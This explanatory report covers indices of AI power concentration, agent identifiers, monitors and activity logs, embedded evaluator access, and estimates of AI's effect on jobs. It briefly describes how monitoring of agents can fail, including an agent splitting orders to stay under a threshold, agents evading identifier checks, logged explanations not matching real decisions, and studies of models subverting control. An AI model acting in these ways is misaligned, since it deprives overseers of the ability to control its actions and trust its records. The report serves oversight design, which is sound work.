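A group of researchers proposed the AI Power Disparity Index in 2025 to bring such different kinds of power into one framework. It is still only a design, so there are no scores to compare from year to year. The researchers start with four groups: academia, civil society (which includes the general public), the technology sector and government. They treat power as a relation between two actors, following the political scientist Robert Dahl, and describe one actor's power over another in six dimensions.

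The Commerce Department's power over Anthropic in June 2026 shows what the dimensions mean:

| Dimension | Meaning | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources the first actor can use | Legal authority over exports |
| Means | How it uses them | An order to withdraw two models |
| Scope | The behaviour it can affect | Which models Anthropic offers |
| Degree | How much it changes the probability of that behaviour | From unlikely to nearly certain |
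| Cost to the first actor | What exerting influence costs it | Possible lawsuits and political opposition |
| Cost to the second actor | What complying or refusing costs it | Lost sales, or penalties for refusing |

Degree is the hardest dimension to measure, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. If Anthropic had a 5% chance of withdrawing the models without the order and a 98% chance with it, the degree was 93 percentage points. If Anthropic had already decided to withdraw them, the degree was close to zero, even though the order would look the same in public records.

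Each of the four groups can have power over the other three, which makes 12 relations. With six dimensions for each relation, the total is 72 entries. The designers suggest that the final version could split the technology sector into ten actors, which would bring the totals to 13 actors, 156 relations and 936 entries. Many of those entries would require confidential information.

The designers recommend choosing indicators with the Delphi method, a way of collecting expert opinion in rounds. Experts from all four groups would first discuss what the index should capture, then anonymously answer questions about which actors and indicators to include and where to get data. After each round, the organisers would summarise the answers and show how much support each idea had, so participants could revise their views. The rounds would continue until the answers stopped changing.

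Anonymity is useful here because some participants have power over others. An academic whose laboratory depends on a technology company's money might not contradict the company's representative in a meeting. But stable answers can still be wrong. Experts could agree on an indicator because it is easy to collect, and company staff would still know far more than anyone else about unreleased models. The organisers would also begin with experts they know and ask them to recommend others. This could make the panel unbalanced, so the designers propose a second round of recruitment to correct it.

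The rest of the work would follow ten steps from a handbook on composite indices by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre:

1. Develop a theoretical framework.
2. Select data.
3. Fill in missing data.
4. Analyse how the indicators relate to one another.
5. Normalise them, which means putting them on a common scale.
6. Weight and combine them.
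7. Test how uncertainty and other choices affect the result.
8. Return to the data to see what drives the score.
9. Compare the index with other indicators.
10. Present the results visually.

The proposal concentrates on the first step. It also tentatively concludes that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups, citing growing private investment, cheaper hardware and the wide availability of capable models. These are all changes in bases of power. The proposal warns against reducing power to resources, so this conclusion is better treated as a hypothesis to test with the index.

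Equal power isn't the goal, because a government should have more say over the law than a company does. A rising score would therefore show a change in who has power, but people would still have to decide whether the change was bad.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

A composite index combines indicators that have no common unit, so someone has to choose how much each one counts. For example, an index might score a cloud company and a government ministry from 0 to 100 on computing power and on legal authority to stop AI systems. Someone would then have to decide how much computing power counts relative to legal authority.

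| | Computing power | Legal authority | Index with 60% weight on computing power | Index with 30% weight on computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 80 | 20 | 56 | 38 |
| Ministry | 10 | 70 | 34 | 52 |

The company ranks first with the first set of weights and the ministry with the second, although neither has changed. The two tie when computing power has a weight of 5/12, or about 42%, so a publisher could report that the company ranks first at any weight above that. This is more informative than a single ranking because readers can see how much the ranking depends on a judgment they might not share.

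Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because the ranking still depends on how the scores were normalised. With equal weights, the company leads by 50 to 40. Suppose its computing power score of 80 means that it owns 80% as much as the largest owner, which has a quarter of the world's total. If computing power is scored as a share of the world's total instead, the company gets 20 and the ministry gets 2.5. The ministry then leads by about 36 to 20, still with equal weights.

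Averaging also lets a high score on one indicator hide a low score on another, as in Sahoo's index for culture. One alternative is to multiply the two scores and take the square root, which penalises actors that are weak in one area. But a ministry with no chips would then score zero, even if it could order any model off the market. "AI Power Disparity Index" accepts that dimensions may not be comparable, and plans to publish a profile of each actor and relation alongside a written report. The separate figures are probably more useful than a total for detecting a dangerous concentration of power, because an extreme advantage in one area may be enough to create one.

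### Can an AI system hold power?

The AI Power Disparity Index counts only human groups as holders of power. It defines power by how some people's wants or intentions affect what others do, so it treats an AI system as something people use to exercise power. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026), by contrast, counts some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It considers five kinds of power: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical.

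Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' claim is about what AI systems do, and doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious or deserve rights. They note that AI systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and carry out trades with little human involvement. Companies and governments aren't people either, but researchers routinely treat them as actors because of their position and effects. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that treating AI as a mere tool can hide concentrated power from the law until that power has already changed institutions.

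One objection to listing the loan system as a separate actor is that the bank chose to use it, set its goals and can turn it off. Listing it separately could help the bank avoid blame for decisions it profits from and make power look less concentrated than it is. If one company's agents make 90% of a country's loan decisions, an index that assigns half of that power to the agents would show two actors with 45% each, and their part of the HHI would fall from 8,100 to 4,050.

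Leaving AI out causes the opposite error. In the city where nobody steers the purchasing agents, an index with no entry for AI would have to count the agents' influence as the vendors' or the mayor's, though neither can direct it. The index would then show power concentrating in human hands when humans had actually lost power.

The disagreement is partly about whether power requires intention, which data cannot settle. But researchers can measure how far people steer a particular system. They could ask the bank to change its instructions, for example to approve more loans to new businesses, and see whether the decisions change as intended. They could also check whether the bank notices when the system departs from its policy. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 decisions follow the bank's instructions, and the other 1,000 follow a pattern that nobody at the bank chose or can correct. An index could credit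 the 9,000 to the bank and list the 1,000 separately as decisions that no person controls. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could use the second number as a measure of the AI system's power, and someone who thinks that only people can hold power could use it as a measure of lost control.

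## Recording what AI agents do

To work out how many of a bank's loan decisions followed its instructions, researchers need records of both the instructions and the decisions. They also need such records to measure override rates, excluded bids and unsupervised spending. Without them, researchers could see that small firms were winning fewer of a city's contracts, but not which contracts agents had awarded.

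### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) assesses three ways to find out who uses agents, and where, why and how. An agent identifier shows others that they are dealing with an agent, and sometimes which one. It could be a watermark on an image or a line of text attached to a payment request. It can also point to an "agent card", which lists details such as the underlying model, the agent's tools and the people responsible for it. Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions as they happen, without necessarily storing them, so that the company running the agent can pause or block them. Activity logs store the actions, in more or less detail, so that people can investigate later.

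Monitoring and logs catch different problems. Suppose the imaginary city lets an agent award contracts of up to $50,000 on its own. A monitor that pauses anything larger would pause a $120,000 order for bus parts, but not three $40,000 orders to the same supplier in one week. Someone who later sorted the log by supplier would notice them quickly. The monitor could also catch them by adding up recent orders, but only if somebody had thought beforehand that an agent might split an order.

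Parts of this system already exist. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard published in 2024, lets the sender of a web request sign it so that the recipient can check where it came from. If suppliers' agents signed their bids this way, the city could tell which company's agent sent each bid, but not who had told the agent to bid.

Public information about agents is patchy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents. It found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%), including 135 of the 240 entries related to safety (56%). Only four developers gave substantive comments when asked to correct the information about their agents. The index describes products rather than how people use them, so it can't show whether a city uses an agent to draft letters or to award contracts. It also excludes agents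 that companies use only internally.

The type of task also isn't enough to show how much freedom an agent has, so records need to cover particular decisions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), software developers rated from 1 to 5 how independently their coding agents worked. For testing, 53% gave a 4 or 5, compared with 34% for planning. But ratings varied much more between developers than between activities, and developer and activity together left 70.3% of the variation unexplained. Some of that is measurement error, but some may come from developers giving agents more freedom for some tasks than for others.

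### A minimum record for one decision

The table shows what the city could record when an agent awards a bus repair contract, and which indicators each field would let it calculate.

| Field | Example | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Who delegated | Head of purchasing, under a standing instruction | Share of delegated decisions that each official controls |
| Agent and model | A vendor's purchasing agent, its version and the model it runs on | Share of decisions that depend on one vendor or model |
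| Permission | May award up to $50,000 without approval | Value of contracts at each level of approval |
| Options seen and dropped | 20 bids, 18 of them dropped before the final comparison | How often the agent excludes each type of supplier |
| Action and amount | Awarded $48,000 to bidder 7 | Money committed without human approval |
| Human review | None before the award; an officer opened the file the next day | Override rate and time per review |
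| People affected | 19 losing bidders, and passengers on three bus routes | Share of affected people who were told, and who appealed |
| Reversal | Bidder 12 appealed, and the city cancelled the award after nine days | Share of attempted reversals that succeed, and how long they take |

For the permission field, the city could use the five-level scale in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026). At level 1, an agent does a limited task only when a person calls on it. At level 3, it carries out multi-step tasks while people supervise it and can interrupt or reverse its actions. At level 5, it holds operational authority within policies that people have set. The paper predicts that most real uses will stay at levels 1 to 3, and records like these would show whether they do. The city should also list the agent's tools and permissions, and the systems it can reach, which *Risks and Controls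 for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls its action space. An agent with a $50,000 limit could do more harm if it also had access to the bidders' database.

The reversal field has to stay open after the award, and it should include failed attempts. If a city cancelled ten awards in a year, it may have tried to cancel only those ten, or it may have tried to cancel 200 and failed 190 times. In the second case, the city has much less control over its agents.

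Some log entries are more reliable than others. If the agent writes down why it dropped a bid, its explanation may not match what determined the choice. The city's own software can more reliably record which files the agent opened and in what order. The city can also check the log against the payment system. If the payment system shows 1,000 payments by agents and the log contains only 940 of them, the city can find out whether the 60 missing payments have anything in common.

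The city should keep the same record for decisions its staff make without agents. Otherwise it will have nothing to compare the agents' decisions with, which would make it much harder to estimate what the agents changed.

Chan and colleagues suggest keeping some logs long after an agent has stopped running. They give the example of an agent that keeps finding and hiring staff for a company, where bias might become visible only after years or across many employers. Business customers often want logs kept briefly or not at all. In 2024 some cloud companies offered not to log their customers' use of language models, though Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring and decisions about public benefits but not public purchasing. Even if the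 list included purchasing, six months would be too short to judge a three-year school meals contract.

### Agents and people the records miss

Anyone with suitable chips can download an open-weight model and run agents on it without an AI company seeing what they do. Chan and colleagues suggest two ways to detect some of these agents. Companies that rent out computing power could notice very large deployments. Banks, shops and other services could refuse requests from agents without an identifier, as the city could when suppliers' agents submit bids.

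An agent could get around the second measure by using a website as a person would. Identifiers could also concentrate power further. If services accept only agents from a few approved companies, everyone else has to use those companies. One possible remedy is a body similar to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free web security certificates. It could certify identifiers for people who run their own agents.

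Agents that pass work to one another create another gap in the records. The city's agent might order school meals from a caterer's agent, which buys from a wholesaler's agent, which books a delivery with a haulier's agent. Each organisation logs its own part, but nobody can put the parts together unless all four use the same reference number. If the number is kept 90% of the time at each hand-off, researchers can follow only 73% of orders through all three. They would lose track of longer chains more often, and these may be the ones people understand least.

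Surveys can reach people who are affected by agents but never use one. These people may not know that an agent was involved, though. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents in their index do not disclose by default that they are AI. Someone rejected by ten employers can't tell whether ten people made those decisions or ten copies of the same agent did, so they probably wouldn't mention the rejections in a survey about AI.

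The city could help by sending every losing bidder a notice with the agent's decision and the reference number. A researcher who interviewed a caterer could then use the number, with the caterer's consent, to find the decision in the log. This would still leave out caterers who never bid because they assumed the agent would reject them.

### Outside access to company data

AI companies hold many of the most useful records, and they have a stake in what the records show. Without access to a company's data, outsiders can't check its claims about how customers use its agents. Two companies have recently given outside evaluators more access.

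In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff roughly the access its own employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, and wants evaluators to see the evidence and share their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in certain categories. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data as one of these categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

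Evaluators with this kind of access can disagree with the company in public. METR drew on extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them aligned and under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce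 can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can refuse its requests for more access. Transluce calls this access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, and many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026).

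The tasks announced for these evaluators do not include measuring effects on society. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described their role as verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and helping to assess alignment (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). OpenAI said its first assessments cover models during training and internal use (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar focus on alignment and on how developers monitor and restrict their own agents. An evaluator could therefore finish all of this work without learning how many decisions other organisations have handed to the company's agents.

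Companies could extend the same arrangements to that question. An embedded researcher could calculate how often customers' agents act without approval in each industry, and publish only the totals. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to be continuous, with detailed reports at least every quarter. Continuous assessment would matter more for measuring slow social change than it does for testing a model. But the AI company wouldn't know whether a bidder had appealed or a city had cancelled a contract, so researchers would have to combine its data with records from the organisations that use the agents.

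The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, but says that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Gyges's objection is strongest where the company being evaluated holds the only copy of the data. If a sample of cities and banks kept their own logs, evaluators could check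 some of the company's figures against them.

### Power over the people in the records

Detailed records of what agents do also contain information about the people who use them. If a woman's agent books her medical appointments, pays her lawyer and donates to a political party, anyone who reads its log can learn much about her private life. Chan and colleagues point out that agents may be easier to watch than people, because their activity passes through a few companies. They warn that governments or companies could abuse this for surveillance.

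The city's record could have the same effect on a smaller scale. It shows which officials override the agents most often and which suppliers appeal. Although the record is meant to detect concentration of power, a mayor who wanted no opposition could use it to concentrate power, by moving those officials to other departments and letting those suppliers' contracts lapse.

Releasing only totals can reduce this danger. The city could publish its override rate without naming any official. But if an office has only one reviewer, the office's rate is that person's rate. Someone could also compare two totals that differ by a single person to work out that person's data. Differential privacy makes this harder by adding random noise, so that any published figure is almost as likely whether or not a given person is in the data. With the usual noise for a simple count, the typical error is about 1.4/ε,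 where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε is 0.5, the error is about 3, which hardly matters for a count of 5,000 appeals but makes a count of four useless. Researchers also can't use totals to answer questions that nobody thought of when choosing what to add up, such as whether the bidders who appealed stopped winning contracts afterwards.

The city could also keep full details for only a random sample of decisions. If agents make 100,000 decisions and the city keeps details of 1,000, it can estimate a 5% override rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, and the other 99% of decisions leave no detailed record. Sampling works much less well for rare events. If ten of the 100,000 decisions were seriously abusive, the sample would have a 90% chance of containing none of them.

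Sampling also makes it hard to follow an order through a chain of agents at different companies, unless the companies coordinate. If four companies each keep a random 1% of their records, the chance that all four keep their records of a given order is one in 100 million. They could instead store everything for a month, draw order reference numbers at random, and all keep only the records with those numbers. Drawing the numbers afterwards also prevents anyone from behaving well only in the decisions that researchers will see.

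A third option is to give the records to an independent custodian. Chan and colleagues mention data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide how others may use the data. They also suggest varying how much detail people can see and how many records they can open. A researcher might get only totals, while an investigator with a compelling reason could ask an adjudicator for one named person's file. US futures regulators already apply some identification rules only to traders above a certain size, and a similar rule could apply to agents that control a lot of money.

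Only custody lets someone trace a single case years later, but it creates an institution that others could hack, pressure or take over. Having one body hold the names and another the decisions would reduce that risk, because linking them would require both to agree. For an ordinary person's shopping agent, even split records are probably more than a monitoring scheme needs, and a small sample of volunteers would do. The case for full records is much stronger for a city's contracts, because the city is spending public money and a losing bidder may need the record to appeal.

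## Working out how much of a change agents caused

An activity log can show that an agent rejected a caterer's bid, but not whether a human officer would have rejected it too. To say how much agents have changed, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without them. This involves four separate questions:

1. Did the outcome change, compared with what past trends or similar places would lead one to expect?
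2. Did AI cause the difference?
3. Did agents cause it, and not chatbots, older AI or ordinary software?
4. Which agent, developer or user was responsible?

Suppose an accounting firm that usually hires 100 graduates a year hires 60. Similar firms that don't use AI cut their hiring by a fifth, so we would expect this firm to hire 80, which leaves 20 unfilled posts to explain. The firm left eight of those empty to pay for a new office. It left five more empty because chatbots made its existing staff faster, and another four because agents now do the work. The partners left the last three empty because they expect agents to improve next year. AI therefore explains 12 of the 40 missing posts, but work done by agents explains only four. Even for those four, one could hold the partners, the agent's vendor or the model's developer responsible.

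Employment is the best test of how well we can work out how much of a change agents caused, because governments and payroll companies count jobs every month. Evidence on most other social effects of AI is thinner. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 768 studies of AI and well-being, nearly all from before 2025, and classed only 28% as quantitative. In the category that includes concentration of power, 64% of the studies were conceptual.

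### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two American research groups, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. They extended the 2005–2019 trend in white-collar employment, which gave about 33.4 million jobs, and compared it with the actual number, about 31.9 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the shortfall comes from a lack of hiring rather than from layoffs, and that AI may be one reason.

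This estimate addresses only the first question, and it depends heavily on the trend. The gap is about 4.5% of the predicted total, but it would shrink to roughly 350,000 if growth had slowed by half a percentage point a year after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI. Such a slowdown is plausible. The US economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, yet unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. An economist quoted in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) explains that the country needs fewer new jobs to keep people employed because the workforce is ageing and immigration is lower. A trend based on 2005 to 2019 does not account for these changes.

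The researchers name two other possible causes, higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. The end of the boom explains the fall in employment since 2023 better than it explains why employment is 1.5 million below its old path. If firms hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, correcting the mistake should only bring employment back to that path, unless firms overcorrected. Higher interest rates could push employment below it.

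Recent US job figures don't establish how much AI has affected demand for workers. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that the share of US jobs that were vacant reached 4.6% in October 2026, the highest since May 2024. Finance and professional services led the increase, though one would expect AI to reduce demand for workers in these fields. But hiring rates held steady, and generative AI may lead employers to advertise more jobs they have little intention of filling. Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026) put October's gain in professional and business services at about 70,000 jobs. Carbonaro reports that the government has since revised down its overall job figures for earlier months.

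### Young workers in exposed jobs

Researchers can get closer to answering the second question by comparing jobs that AI could do with jobs that it couldn't. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) does this with payroll records from ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how far language models could speed up or take over their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

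Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The decline comes mainly from reduced hiring and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people use AI mostly to help with their own work. Interest rates and remote work don't readily explain that pattern.

*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a separate note by the same researchers, tested the interest rate explanation. Jobs sensitive to interest rates, such as construction jobs, tend to be less exposed to AI. The gap for young workers has also kept widening long after rates peaked. Interest rates are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap, though the data on interest rates didn't distinguish between young and old workers.

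Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive rather than causal, and they acknowledge several weaknesses. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, and it shrinks when they account for education. When they compare workers within the same firm and month, a clear decline begins only in 2024, so other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier drop.

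Such adjustments can remove some of AI's effect along with the effects of other causes. If a firm stopped hiring for every job because of AI, a comparison within that firm would show no difference between exposed and unexposed jobs. Adjusting for education can create a similar problem. Degree holders may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, but if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment would remove part of its effect.

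The same pattern appears outside the United States. In Sweden, registered unemployment has risen 45% in white-collar occupations since November 2022 and fallen 6% in blue-collar ones, according to *Sweden's White-Collar Workers Now Bear the Brunt of Unemployment* (Farrahi and Enfeldt, 2026). Among white-collar occupations, it rose 47% in the quarter most exposed to generative AI and 10% in moderately exposed ones. Farrahi and Enfeldt stress that this is a correlation, because an economic downturn began at about the same time. But earlier Swedish downturns hit blue-collar workers hardest, so an ordinary recession doesn't fully explain the pattern.

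The main evidence against a large effect is that total employment has held up. In the ADP data, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% overall. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people use Claude for. It detected no effect on employment but found that real wage growth was 6.7% lower in highly exposed occupations. Edlich and Slok work for the investment firm Apollo.

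Edlich and Slok's employment result is compatible with the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, because a loss confined to people under 26 could easily be too small to notice in an occupation's total employment. The results on pay are harder to reconcile. The payroll study found that firms were adjusting employment and not base pay. Hiring fewer juniors, who earn less, should raise an occupation's average pay, so it wouldn't explain Edlich and Slok's pay result. The two studies measured exposure differently, which might explain the discrepancy.

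In a Strada Institute survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters, 46% of employers that had at least explored AI said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025, and 13% said they had reduced it (Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026)). These are shares of employers, so the total number of entry-level jobs could still have fallen. If 46 firms each hired one more graduate and 13 firms each hired ten fewer, there would be 84 fewer jobs for graduates.

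*Frozen job ladder*, by the bank RBC, argues that it is too early to blame AI for a lasting break in employment, since computers and the internet raised productivity growth above 3% a year and nothing similar had happened yet. This is a better argument against an economy-wide transformation than against a change in one age group, because firms could stop hiring junior analysts without visibly affecting national productivity.

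Together, these studies make it likely that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, although how much of the 19% gap it caused is unknown. They provide little evidence that AI had reduced total employment by mid-2026.

### Firms that adopt and firms that don't

A more direct approach is to compare firms that use AI agents with firms that don't. The usual method is called difference-in-differences:

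Estimate = (change among adopters) − (change among non-adopters)

Suppose firms that adopt agents cut their hiring by 6%, while other firms cut theirs by 2%. If we use the 2% cut as an estimate of what adopters would have done without agents, the estimated effect of agents is −6 − (−2) = −4 percentage points. This is correct if hiring would have changed by the same percentage in both groups without agents, and if the adopters' agents don't affect hiring at the other firms.

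The first condition fails if firms adopt agents because they are already in trouble and want to save money. Researchers can check whether hiring at adopters and other firms moved in parallel before adoption, although that doesn't guarantee it would have continued to do so. The second condition is harder to check. It fails if adopters lower their prices and take customers from other firms, which then hire less, or if other firms hire the graduates whom adopters turn away.

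The table shows three situations with exactly the same data, assuming that each group does half of all hiring.

| | Change in both groups without agents | Effect on adopters | Effect on other firms | Effect on all hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents affect only adopters | −2% | −4 points | 0 | −2 points |
| Adopters take customers from other firms | 0% | −6 points | −2 points | −4 points |
| Other firms hire the people adopters turn away | −4% | −2 points | +2 points | 0 |

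The estimate is 4 points in every row, but the effect on total hiring ranges from 4 points to zero. When adopters take customers from other firms, the method treats the resulting fall in those firms' hiring as a general downturn and subtracts it.

Comparisons between occupations have the same weakness. If 100 young people would have worked in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, but ten of the first group take other jobs instead, the groups become 90 and 110. The first group is then 18% smaller than the second, even though nobody is out of work. In the ADP data, total employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by only about 2%, while it grew in every older age group. Some of the 19% gap could therefore come from young people finding different work. They may still be worse off if that work pays less or offers no chance to advance.

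Some researchers do compare firms that have adopted AI with firms that have not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that adoption is also hard to measure in such studies, and that firms may change their hiring in anticipation of AI. The accounting firm that left three posts empty because it expected better agents would count as a non-adopter if it had not bought any yet.

When agents affect a whole society, there may be no unaffected group to compare with. If agents reduced hiring by 10% at every firm and by a further 4 points at firms that adopted them, comparing adopters with other firms would show only the 4 points. Kulveit and colleagues' thesis is largely about this kind of effect, such as a government that pays less attention to all its citizens because it needs fewer of them to work. Comparing countries helps a little, but countries trade with one another and often use the same models.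 A country that avoided AI would probably be unusual in other ways too.

### Rollouts, lotteries, outages and simulations

Four other designs can provide better comparisons in some situations. One is a staggered rollout, in which departments of the imaginary city get agents at different times and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. The city has to avoid comparing departments that have just got agents with those that got them earlier. Suppose agents lower the share of contracts going to small firms by 2 points in a department's first year and by another 3 points in its second. The parks department gets agents in 2027 and the roads department in 2028. During 2028 the share falls by 2 points in roads and 3 in parks, so if the city used parks as the comparison group, agents would appear to have raised the share in roads by a point. Once every department has agents, the city no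 longer has a comparison group.

Random assignment is the best protection against differences between adopters and others. The city could draw lots to decide which departments get agents, much as Velez and colleagues randomly assigned people to chatbots with and without hidden instructions. To detect effects on firms without agents, a national programme could give agents to 20% of firms in some randomly chosen towns and 80% in others, then compare the firms without agents in the two sets of towns. If those firms hire less where agents are common, other firms' agents are probably affecting them. This design would miss effects that cross town borders or take ten years to appear.

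When an AI service fails for a day, researchers can see which decisions stop and who can take over. But an outage measures the effect of suddenly losing agents, which can differ greatly from the effect of having adopted them. In the earlier example, the purchasing office got 60 points of value before it had agents and gets 80 with them, but would get only 30 if it switched them off, because the city has since let its staff go. An outage would suggest that agents are worth 50 points, although adopting them added only 20. A short outage can also exaggerate or hide dependence on agents, since officials may postpone their work until the next day.

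Simulation is the only one of the four methods that can represent a whole society with and without agents. Researchers could build a model of a labour market, check that it reproduces past changes in hiring, and then remove the agents. But the result may depend on assumptions nobody can check yet. A model in which displaced clerks find similar work within six months will predict much less harm than one in which they never do. Running the model under both assumptions would at least show how much the predicted harm depends on that choice.

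### Telling agents apart from other AI

None of the employment studies separates the effect of agents from that of chatbots. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly measure exposure by which tasks language models could help with, whether through a chatbot or an agent. Records of Claude use come closer to separating the two, because they distinguish tasks that people hand over from tasks they do with help. But a handed-over task doesn't always involve an agent, since someone can paste a document into a chatbot and copy out the answer.

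Timing puts a rough upper limit on how much of the gap for young workers agents caused. The gap was already 15% in July 2025 and reached 19% in June 2026. If agents had little effect on hiring before July 2025, and the gap would otherwise have stayed at 15%, agents account for at most about 4 of the 19 points. Both assumptions are debatable. Without agents, the gap might have narrowed as firms recovered from the earlier causes, in which case agents would be responsible for more than 4 points.

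A better test would take firms that already used chatbots and compare those that added agents with similar firms that didn't. Researchers would need dated records of which tasks agents took over and what ordinary software the firms bought at the same time. Many firms also reorganise when they install agents, so researchers would need to find out how much the reorganisation alone had changed. Similarly, the study of Claude conversations couldn't establish which of several possible causes had raised disempowerment potential.

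### When either cause would have been enough

Responsibility becomes harder to assign when causes overlap. Suppose two agents screen bids for a city, one for price and one for references, and both reject the same caterer. The usual test is whether the caterer would have stayed in the running without a given agent. It would not, because the other agent would still have rejected the bid. By this test, neither agent is responsible, even though the caterer would have stayed in the running if neither had screened the bids.

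One solution adapts the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's method for dividing a group's gains among its members. Each cause's share is the amount it adds when it arrives, averaged over every order in which the causes could arrive. If the price agent comes first, it causes the rejection and the references agent adds nothing. In the opposite order, the references agent causes the rejection, so each agent gets half the responsibility.

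The method also works for causes whose effects overlap only partly. Suppose, for illustration, that AI alone would have caused a shortfall of 0.9 million white-collar jobs, higher interest rates alone would have caused a shortfall of 1.0 million, and both together 1.5 million.

| | AI | Interest rates | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost if this were the only cause | 0.9 million | 1.0 million | 1.9 million |
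| Jobs restored by removing this cause alone | 0.5 million | 0.6 million | 1.1 million |
| Shapley share | 0.7 million | 0.8 million | 1.5 million |

AI's Shapley share is 0.7 million jobs, the average of the 0.9 million it adds to the shortfall when counted first and the 0.5 million it adds when counted second. Only the Shapley shares add up to the actual shortfall, which makes them convenient for a report. But a government considering limits on AI while interest rates stay high should use 0.5 million, because that is how many jobs the limits could restore.

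Shapley shares can also hide whether one agent could have changed the outcome alone. Suppose the city rejects a bid only if both agents object. Either agent could then have saved the caterer by not objecting, but each still gets half the responsibility, the same share as when neither could have saved it alone. An official who wants to fix the system needs to know which of the two situations occurred.

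The shares depend on how one counts the agents, too. If the references agent runs as two copies, and any one of the three agents would have been enough to reject the bid, the price agent's share falls from a half to a third, although its behaviour is the same. Calculating exact shares also requires knowing what would have happened under every combination of causes. With ten causes there are 1,024 combinations, and nobody has observed more than a few of them.

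A court can use a causal share to determine how much a party contributed to a loss, but it needs other evidence to decide whether that party acted reasonably or deserves blame. For example, an agent may have followed its user's instructions exactly, or its vendor may have known about a fault and kept quiet.

### When the cause lies in the group

Dividing responsibility among agents makes less sense when the harm comes from how they interact. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that arises from the interaction of a system's parts and can't be deduced from the parts alone. Two experimental studies from November 2026 provide evidence that groups of agents can behave in ways their members rarely do alone.

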